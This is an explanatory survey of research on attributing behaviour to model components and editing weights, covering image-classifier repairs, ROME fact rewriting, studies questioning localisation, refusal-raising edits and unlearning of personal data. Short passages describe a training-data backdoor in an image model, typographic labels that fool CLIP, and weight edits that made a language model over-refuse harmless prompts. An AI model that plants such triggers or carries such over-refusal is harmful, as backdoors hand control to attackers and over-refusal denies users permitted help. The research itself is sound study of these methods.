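The first edit corrected the ResNet-50's prediction for an image of a ballpoint pen, which it had labelled a keyboard. The images whose margins changed most, in either direction, also contained pen-like objects, so most of the side effects don't show up in an average over all of ImageNet. Shah and colleagues could correct every error in ImageNet's validation set this way, with a median accuracy loss of at most 0.2%. But each correction was a separate edit to the original model, and the losses could build up if a developer applied many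 edits together.

The waterbird model had learned to rely on watery backgrounds as a shortcut, and the hair-colour model relied on gender, as the horse classifier did on its watermark. COAR-EDIT used at most 20 labelled training images per group, but Shah and colleagues also needed a validation set with group labels to choose k.

The blue square was a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to control the model later. Half of the training images of aeroplanes had the square, and adding it to other images made the model call them aeroplanes. The text experiment used CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. A label reading "taxi" on a household object could make CLIP classify the object as a taxi. The researchers used artificial labels to choose which rows to ablate, and the edit also worked on photographs of real labels.

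Shah and colleagues didn't repeat the edits with leave-one-out scores, so these experiments don't show how much COAR's better forecasts contributed. They also acknowledge that ablation is probably not the best way to edit a model.

### When effects don't add up

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) dispute that linear scores work in general. They patched pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and compared each pair's joint effect on gender bias with the sum of the two heads' separate effects. For some pairs, the joint effect was noticeably larger or smaller than the sum.

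Part of this difference may come from how they measured bias. Given a prompt such as "The technician told the customer that she", they divided the probability of a continuation in which the woman is the technician by the probability of one in which she is the customer. They measured the percentage change in this ratio after patching in activations from the same prompt with "he". If two heads each raise the ratio by 10%, together they raise it by 21%, even though their effects on the logarithm of the ratio add exactly. COAR's margin is a difference between logits, so it doesn't create this kind of interaction.

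Yan and colleagues search for the set of components with the largest joint effect. They give each component a setting between 0 (original activation) and 1 (patched activation), and adjust all the settings together by gradient descent. A penalty gradually pushes each setting towards 0 or 1 until few enough components remain. They compare this with two simpler methods, top-k, which scores each component alone and takes the highest scorers, and greedy search, which adds one component at a time and retests all the remaining ones after each addition.

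For GPT-2 medium, with 40% of the heads patched, the chosen sets had these effects on one bias dataset:

| Method | Effect on bias | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Gradient search | 0.233 | 1.56 |

Interactions between heads mattered more in Llama-3.2-1B. On the same dataset, top-k's effect fell from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%, so adding heads with high individual scores weakened the combined effect. Gradient search's effect rose from 0.366 to 2.449 over the same range.

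Gradient search may miss the best set of components, and someone has to specify the measure in advance. Each set it finds also serves only one purpose, whereas COAR's scores can be used to predict the effect of any ablation.

### A stable ranking can be wrong

COAR's many ablations take a lot of compute on large language models, so developers often rank components with scores that need less. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of ranking the rows of weight matrices in five language models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero removes that number.

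If a ranking is faithful, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues measured the harm by perplexity. A perplexity of about 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. They also measured each ranking's stability by comparing the version based on 8 sample texts with the one based on 128, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same.

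The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any removal, were:

| Ranking based on | Spearman correlation | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | – | 762,286 |
| Size of weights | – | About 1,050,000 |
| Size of weights and inputs (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
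| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |

Mean activation ranked the components almost identically with either set of texts, but removing the lowest-ranked 30% ruined the model's performance. LRP's ranking changed the most between the two sets, yet pruning by it did far less damage.

Mean activation can rank rows consistently across samples of texts without measuring how much each row contributes to the next layer. Suppose one row always outputs 10, which the next layer multiplies by 0, and another always outputs 0.1, which the next layer multiplies by 50. Mean activation ranks the first row higher for every sample, although the first row contributes 0 and the second contributes 5. A stability check can show that a ranking depends on the choice of texts, but only removing the rows shows whether they matter.

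The attribution methods were comparatively better, but using them to remove components could still do serious damage. Removing the 30% of components with the lowest integrated-gradients scores cut the model's average accuracy on eight tests from 67% to 38%, not far above the roughly 30% of a ruined model. The best method also varied. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the lowest 10% by mean activation left perplexity at 19, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57. Removing the lowest 20% by mean activation ruined that model as well.

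### Different rows, same refusal

Eswar and colleagues then tested whether they could use the scores to find rows responsible for a particular behaviour. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often, so they looked for rows that favoured opening words such as "Sure" over "Unfortunately", and that did so more strongly for harmful prompts than for similar harmless ones. They set the highest-scoring rows to zero, using a penalty to protect rows needed for ordinary text.

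The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused 49% of harmful prompts about hate before editing. For hate and crime, edits based on LRP, integrated gradients or both combined raised refusals to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Edits based on mean activation lowered refusals on hate to 12%.

To check that the particular rows mattered, the researchers zeroed equal numbers of random rows in the same layers. For crime, the model refused 93% of harmful prompts with LRP's rows zeroed, and an average of 26% with random rows zeroed.

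The edits raised refusals on harmless prompts that look harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, LRP's edit had to remove about 10% of the rows, and the model could no longer solve any of the maths problems.

LRP and integrated gradients selected mostly different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was 3% to 6%. At 5%, two sets of 100 rows share only about 10. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that zeroing any one of many sets of rows is enough to produce it.

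Answering a harmful request may take many steps that are all needed, like the two parts of the AND model from earlier. Breaking any one of them would then produce a refusal, so many disjoint edits could succeed even though none covers the whole mechanism. This kind of redundancy differs from having backups, where removing one part would change nothing.

Eswar and colleagues call a ranking faithful if zeroing its top rows has the intended effect and zeroing random rows in the same layers does not. They don't claim that the top rows are necessary or unique. A developer can use these rows to change the model's behaviour, but can't infer that refusal is located in them.

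### Strengthening and adding components

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) strengthens some components and weakens others, whereas COAR-EDIT and the refusal edits can only remove them. It starts from a steering vector, the difference between a model's average activations when its answers have some trait, such as truthfulness, and when they don't. It uses this vector to choose permanent changes to the weights of attention heads and neurons, instead of steering with it while the model runs.

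Each component's score g is the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The strength of the edit is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α control how large and how widespread the edits are. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, components scoring 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 get strengths of 1, 0 and −0.33. The edit changes a component's output only along v, and mostly on inputs for which the component already writes strongly in that direction.

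Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. But g doesn't measure the effect of ablating a component. A component can write strongly along v and still matter little if later layers cancel its output, so a high score needs the same kind of check as the rankings above.

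*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) scores each component by its signed direct contribution to a word's logit. Suppose one component adds 9, another 1,400 add 0.05 each, and 1,380 subtract 0.05 each. The net contribution is 10, and the first component supplies 90% of it. If we ignore the signs, the contributions total 148, and reaching 90% of that takes 2,485 components. In the paper, using the net total reduced the number of components behind a typical prediction from thousands to dozens.

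Oskin tested these small sets by ablation. In a model with GPT-2 small's design, eight components were typically enough to produce the same word as the full model when Oskin zeroed all the others at that word position. Eight randomly chosen components never produced the same word in 115 predictions. The eight selected components still depend on the rest of the model, because the components at earlier positions keep running.

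Oskin also names components, inferring what each one writes from the words it helps to predict and what it reads from its weights. The weights identified 58.9% of a neuron's eight strongest inputs, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Oskin added an association the model lacked by setting a spare neuron's input and output weights from the model's own weights, without training. The target word rose from 578th place to first in the model's predictions, and the error on other text increased by 0.25%. When an edit is made before the second layer, only 10% of what it adds keeps its direction until the output, compared with up to 80% in the last third of the network.

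## Finding and rewriting a fact in GPT-2 XL

Oskin put a new association into a spare neuron, but correcting a fact that a model has already learned seems to require finding it first. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out to do both in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". Their work established a procedure called locate-then-edit, in which a researcher finds the layer that seems to hold a fact and then rewrites that layer's weights. The rewriting worked well, but later experiments found that its success depended little on locating the fact first.

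### Hiding the subject and restoring one activation

Causal tracing, their method for locating facts, is a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt and save the activation at every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses most of the information about the subject. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.
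3. Run it with the same noise, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with its saved value. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token.

The recovery in step 3 is the indirect effect of that activation:

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered much of the loss, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. But restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, also recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

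To see which components were responsible, they restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Restoring one MLP's output had almost no effect, so they got these figures by restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, which identifies a range of layers rather than a single one.

In another test, the researchers restored an activation while holding the MLPs at their noisy values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that these activations normally act through the MLPs above them. Holding attention at its noisy values did not remove the effect.

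Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

Individual facts often differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 of a model, depending on the wording of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the noise level matters too. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, and found that a third of that noise level did too little damage for tracing to work.

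### Deriving the edit

Their editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces the neurons' activations, and the second, W, turns them into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a lookup table. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v = Wk is the output that carries the subject's properties. (Attention heads also have keys and values, but these are different quantities.)

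Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. Assume that training has chosen the W that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should keep this error as small as possible while returning the new value v\* for the subject's key k\*, so that W′k\* = v\*. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, gives

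W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W from the equation for W′, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Substituting this into W′k\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the gap between the output we want and the current one. The edit is rank-one, like the repairs to image classifiers described earlier. The keys stored during training are not known, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that occur when the model processes Wikipedia text.

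C reduces the change's effect on keys that occur often. Suppose each key has two numbers, each value has one, and the sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let W = (2, 0), k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = 7.

- The current output for k\* is 2, so the gap is 5.
- C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25, so Λ = 5/1.25 = 4.
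- The change to W is 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4), so W′ = (3, 4), which returns 7 for k\*.

The output for the common key changes by 1 and the output for the rare key by 4, so the total squared error is 4 × 1² + 4² = 20. An even split of the change, W′ = (4.5, 2.5), would also return 7 for k\*, but with an error of 31.25.

To find k\*, ROME averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token when the subject follows each of 50 short random texts. To find v\*, it uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The formula then changes the weights in one step. The search is for an output that works at whichever layer the researcher has chosen, regardless of where the old fact was stored.

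### How well ROME rewrites facts

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The edited model should do the same for paraphrases, but keep the true answer for similar subjects, such as other physicists. For GPT-2 XL, the success rates on 7,500 of these edits were:

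| Method | Original prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Knowledge Neurons, which picks neurons by gradient-based attribution and edits their weights, hardly changed the answers. ROME was the only method tested whose edits carried over to paraphrases without changing answers about similar subjects. After the edit to the fact about Pierre Curie, for example, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

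On zsRE, an older set of questions, ROME succeeded on 99.8% of edits, and accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. The accuracy figure is a weak test of side effects, because the unrelated facts were chosen at random and an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a separate edit to name the Space Needle as a Paris landmark. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

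Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits generalized to paraphrases best when made at the subject's last token, around the 18th layer, close to the location that causal tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store facts.

### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Two averages can peak in the same place even if tracing doesn't help to decide where to edit a particular fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

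For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, which was the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. If it is best to edit a fact where the model stores it, the two should rise together. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

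Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance comes from the last layer's lower score, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little on paraphrases, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. It also did not help with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The trends were similar in GPT-2 XL.

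To test whether knowing where a fact is helps with other kinds of edit, Hase and colleagues changed the editing task in four ways and applied ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one or five layers to each version. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance from tracing for any of the four methods.

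| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer given under noise more probable | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable despite noise on the subject | 3.2 |

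Fact Forcing has no practical use. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with the same noisy input and target answer. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results. The Fact Erasure result is more surprising, because knowing a fact's location would seem most useful for removing it.

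### Why restoring and rewriting come apart

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Suppose layer 15 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" and no other layer affects that logit. Noise on the subject removes this contribution, and restoring layer 15 brings it back. Restoring layer 6 has no effect, so causal tracing correctly gives layer 6 a score of zero. But an edit to layer 6 could still add 8 to the logit of "Paris". The logit of "Paris" would then be 3 higher than that of "Seattle", even though layer 15 would still add 5 to "Seattle".

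Causal tracing measures which activations carry the information that leads to the current answer. An edit succeeds wherever a change to the weights can outweigh that information. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. In Fact Forcing, noise removes the information about the subject and the edit has to make up for the loss, as restoration does in causal tracing, so edit success matches the tracing results more closely.

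*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another way an edit can work in the wrong place. Suppose an MLP has two neurons. The first neuron's activation is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but the next matrix multiplies it by zero, so it has no effect on the output. The second could change the answer, but its activation is 0 for both landmarks. The activation vectors are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum.

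Suppose a researcher now patches only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1), giving (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, which changes the answer. The model was not using either neuron to tell the landmarks apart, but the researcher might conclude from the changed answer that v encodes the landmark's location.

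Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small's name task, in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the name circuit. They also showed that a patch along one direction corresponds approximately to a rank-one weight edit. ROME can therefore succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway. This explains how the same edit could work at layers with and without the fact, though it doesn't show how often ROME works this way.

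### Random attention heads did as well

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behaviour resides. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had made the model more truthful by adding a direction to the outputs of the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones.

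Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random heads, choosing a new set each time. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), but this may not show that they encode truthfulness. The direction added to each head came from the same activations used to select the heads, so the random heads may have received worse edits.

To compare the locations fairly, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each one by training the model to prefer true answers to false ones, allowing changes only through the chosen heads. Training through the 16 selected heads worked about as well as unrestricted training, but training through the random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of them worked as well as unrestricted training. None of the five had activations that separated true answers from false ones well.

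This was one behaviour in one model, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't establish that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Nor does it establish that monitoring that location would reveal whether the model is being truthful. The same caution applies to the refusal rows in the previous section. The selected heads were slightly more effective at changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, however, so they may be special in some narrower sense.

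The refusal experiments compared the chosen rows with random ones only by setting them to zero, so a trained edit to the random rows might have worked just as well.

### Fine-tuning had been set up badly

Ordinary fine-tuning looked much worse than ROME in the CounterFact results. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning with two small changes could match or beat specialised methods at inserting many facts. One change was to train only on the words of the new answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) identified a flaw in how earlier comparisons had run fine-tuning, in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*.

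In those comparisons, a model was trained on each fact until it had memorised it, without returning to earlier ones. Normal training goes through the whole set of examples repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts one at a time, it ended up answering 96% of the last 200 correctly but only 51% of the first 200, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. Repeated passes over the whole set fixed this. The table gives results for one fine-tuning method, FT-M, on the zsRE questions.

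| Model | Edits that succeed, one fact at a time (%) | Edits that succeed, repeated passes (%) | Paraphrases, one fact at a time (%) | Paraphrases, repeated passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 |

Updating the weights after each fact also damaged the models' general abilities. Averaging the gradients over a batch of facts before each update greatly reduced the damage.

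Earlier fine-tuning methods had also relied on locate-then-edit work to choose which part of the model to train. Yang and colleagues instead tested 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, separately training five parts of each of its 32 layers (the whole layer, the attention, the MLP and each of two MLP matrices). Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the original prompts, as we would expect if many layers can override a fact. Training early layers worked best on paraphrased prompts, while training later layers best preserved the model's general abilities.

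They prioritized general abilities and chose the second MLP matrix, the one ROME edits, in layer 22 of Llama-3-8B and layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, they chose all of layer 23. They made these choices without using an attribution method.

After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, LocFT-BF had a success rate of 99.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best competing method and 26.2% for MEMIT. The model's average score on five general tests was 57.3 before the LocFT-BF edits and 57.0 after them.

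Yang and colleagues then made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Searching every location in a model this size would have taken too much computation, so they carried the location over from the 7-billion-weight version, using either the same layer number or the same relative depth. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the original prompts but only 57.6% of paraphrases, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. The method also has to keep the earlier facts and train on them again whenever new ones are added, although each edit takes less than a second on the smaller models.

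### Attribution aimed at the edit

Trying every layer is expensive, and an attribution score can be a cheaper guide if it measures something relevant to the edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, score each layer by

Σ (gradient of the error on the old answer) · (gradient of the error on the new answer)

Both gradients are with respect to that layer's weights, and the sum runs over a sample of facts. The score is high when changes to the layer strongly affect both answers in similar ways.

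Editing the same layer for every fact can be enough. In GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer rewrote zsRE facts with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% when Datta and colleagues chose the best layer for each fact. They also developed a score for choosing layers, which found good ones 30 to 60 times faster than testing every layer. With R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, the layer chosen by the score reached 95.9% on CounterFact, and the layer chosen by causal tracing reached 94.2%. On a set of biographies, the score's layer reached 74.8%, causal tracing's 68.9%, and the best fixed layer 82.6%. The gains over causal tracing are modest, and they come from a score that includes the new answer, which causal tracing does not use.

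Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with these, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits. Even at a good location, edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long. The search for v\* had used only a fully masked answer, although the model also has to complete partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the search restored much of the performance.

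### Attribution before and after an edit

Causal tracing examines a model before anyone has changed it. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compare GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B before and after edits by ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and also after supplying the new fact in the prompt. Let h be the running total before a component adds its output c. The component's contribution to an answer y is

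C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

A component that raises the probability of "Paris" from 10% to 20% therefore contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Cao and colleagues subtract a component's contribution before the edit from its contribution after, and average the difference over about 50 successful edits for each method. They do the same for failed edits.

In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers supplied most of the increase in support for the new answer. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers reduced support for the old one. This happened even with ROME, which changes only an MLP.

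Cao and colleagues measured contributions only at the last token of the prompt, whereas ROME's edit acts at the subject's last token. Attention then has to carry the result forward, as Meng and colleagues had proposed. The comparison shows how the new answer reaches the output but not where the edit stored it, so it isn't evidence against storage in MLPs.

Cao and colleagues used their results to design a steering method, MEGA. It learns a mapping from activations on prompts with the old fact to activations on prompts with the new one, and applies that mapping when a prompt resembles the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, MEGA gave the new answer for 93% of paraphrases, compared with 80% for ROME. MEGA also kept the new answer more often when the prompt cast doubt on the new fact. For one kind of these prompts, it kept the new answer every time, compared with 7% of the time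 for ROME.

It is less clear how much of this comes from attribution. An earlier steering method that changes only the last layer averaged 0.93 over five measures, compared with 0.96 for MEGA. Steering layers 31–47 gave the same average as steering layers 15–40, the range Cao and colleagues chose. The choice of layers mattered more when they steered only the attention outputs, where the average was 0.84 for layers 20–36 and 0.59 for layers 31–47.

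A second dataset tested whether edits carry over to related questions. For example, the musician Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so after an edit that gives him a different sibling, the model should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the label's founder. In GPT-2 XL, ROME rewrote 96% of the facts, but the edited model answered none of the indirect questions correctly. MEGA rewrote 80% of the facts, and the edited model answered 45% of the indirect questions correctly.

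## Deleting personal data from weights whose location is known

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased. If a language model has memorised someone's phone number, the surest way to comply is to retrain the model without it, but retraining a large model costs far too much. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the existing model. Researchers specify a forget set of data the model should lose and a retain set of data it should keep.

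Rewriting a fact can work in many layers, because the edit only has to outweigh the old answer. Deletion has to remove the information itself, because a little further training may bring back a phone number that the model has stopped giving but still stores in its weights. Finding the right weights might therefore matter more for deletion than for rewriting.

It is hard to test whether unlearning removes personal data from a model's weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a phone number. Researchers can infer a location and then check whether unlearning changed the weights there. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) did this for hundreds of concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly altered the weights it had linked to each concept, while ablating those weights removed the knowledge. But Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in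 *LACUNA*, point out that using one attribution method to judge another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong.

### Lookup layers against random neurons

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter, but that the usual methods select the wrong components. They suspected that methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, tend to select the components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Editing those components would leave the fact itself in place. They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. Using data on 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

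Guo and colleagues then trained three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Each method could update the same number of weights. To test whether the true sports could still be recovered, they retrained each edited model on the true answers for half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the deleted information when they had used causal tracing to choose the weights, and about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions, by more than 40 percentage points. Edits to random MLPs, included as a control, did not match the lookup edits.

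The retraining result comes from only one of their tasks. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of the players restored the true sport for the other half. For facts from CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing, whichever weights they had edited. They also used probes to show that the lookup edits had removed most traces of the true sport from the activations, but this is weaker evidence, because they had also used probes to choose which layers to edit.

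In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to delete a tenth of it (the forget set) from two models while keeping the rest (the retain set). Three methods each chose 10% of the models' MLP neurons, and unlearning could change only those neurons' outgoing weights. WAGLE starts from a first-order estimate of the effect of setting each weight to zero, then adjusts for likely damage to the retain set. MemFlex looks for weights where the gradients for the two sets point in different directions. Activations picks neurons that are strongly active on the forget set.

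For unlearning, they used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model. They measured memorisation by how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. A model that needs 2 words out of 10 scores 0.8. Stronger unlearning usually makes a model lose more of the knowledge it should keep, so they blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. The area under that curve is larger when a method forgets more for the same loss of retained knowledge.

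| Neurons chosen by | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

These methods might simply have chosen the wrong neurons. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained all of a model's weights on the retain set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights on the forget set.
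3. They ran unlearning on exactly those weights, and separately on a different random 10%.

Knowing the right weights made no clear difference. With NPO on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the right weights and 0.625 for the random ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the smallest p-value was 0.31. Five runs per condition could miss a small effect, but the average gap in area was never more than 0.018. When each MLP was trained to reproduce the outputs of the model never trained on the forget set, the random weights could match those outputs about as well as the right ones.

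The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues also found that choosing weights by their effect on the output was often no better than updating the whole model. They saw the advantage of their lookup layers when they changed the question format or retrained the model. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention, but two models can have the same balance and differ in how easily the deleted knowledge comes back.

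### Training personal details into chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues built a testbed for checking whether deleted knowledge returns when its location in the weights is known. They invented 1,200 people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about an invented person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in to preserve the models' general abilities, could change all the weights.

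The smallest share of weights per group that worked was 5%, because the models could not reliably memorise the details with 1% or 2%. The details to delete come from three groups and are stored in 15% of the eligible weights, while the details to keep come from the other three groups. For each kind of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, choosing only people whose details the model had demonstrably memorised.

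Their localisation score measures whether unlearning changed the right weights. The score is an AUC, the chance that unlearning changed a random weight from the 15% more than a random weight from outside it. Suppose two weights in the 15% changed by 5 and 2, and three outside it changed by 4, 1 and 1. The weight from the 15% changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A method scores 0.5 if it changes weights without regard to where the details are, and 1 if it is perfectly targeted.

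Besides the size of the change, Boglioni and colleagues computed other measures, such as whether unlearning reversed the change that had stored the details. For each method, they reported the measure that gave the highest score, so a low score is unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of measure.

### An oracle and three ordinary methods

Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with an oracle, a method that receives the list of right weights and may change nothing else. The oracle's training objective is simple. It raises the error on the forget set while lowering the error on the retain set:

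loss = α × (error on retain set) − γ × (error on forget set)

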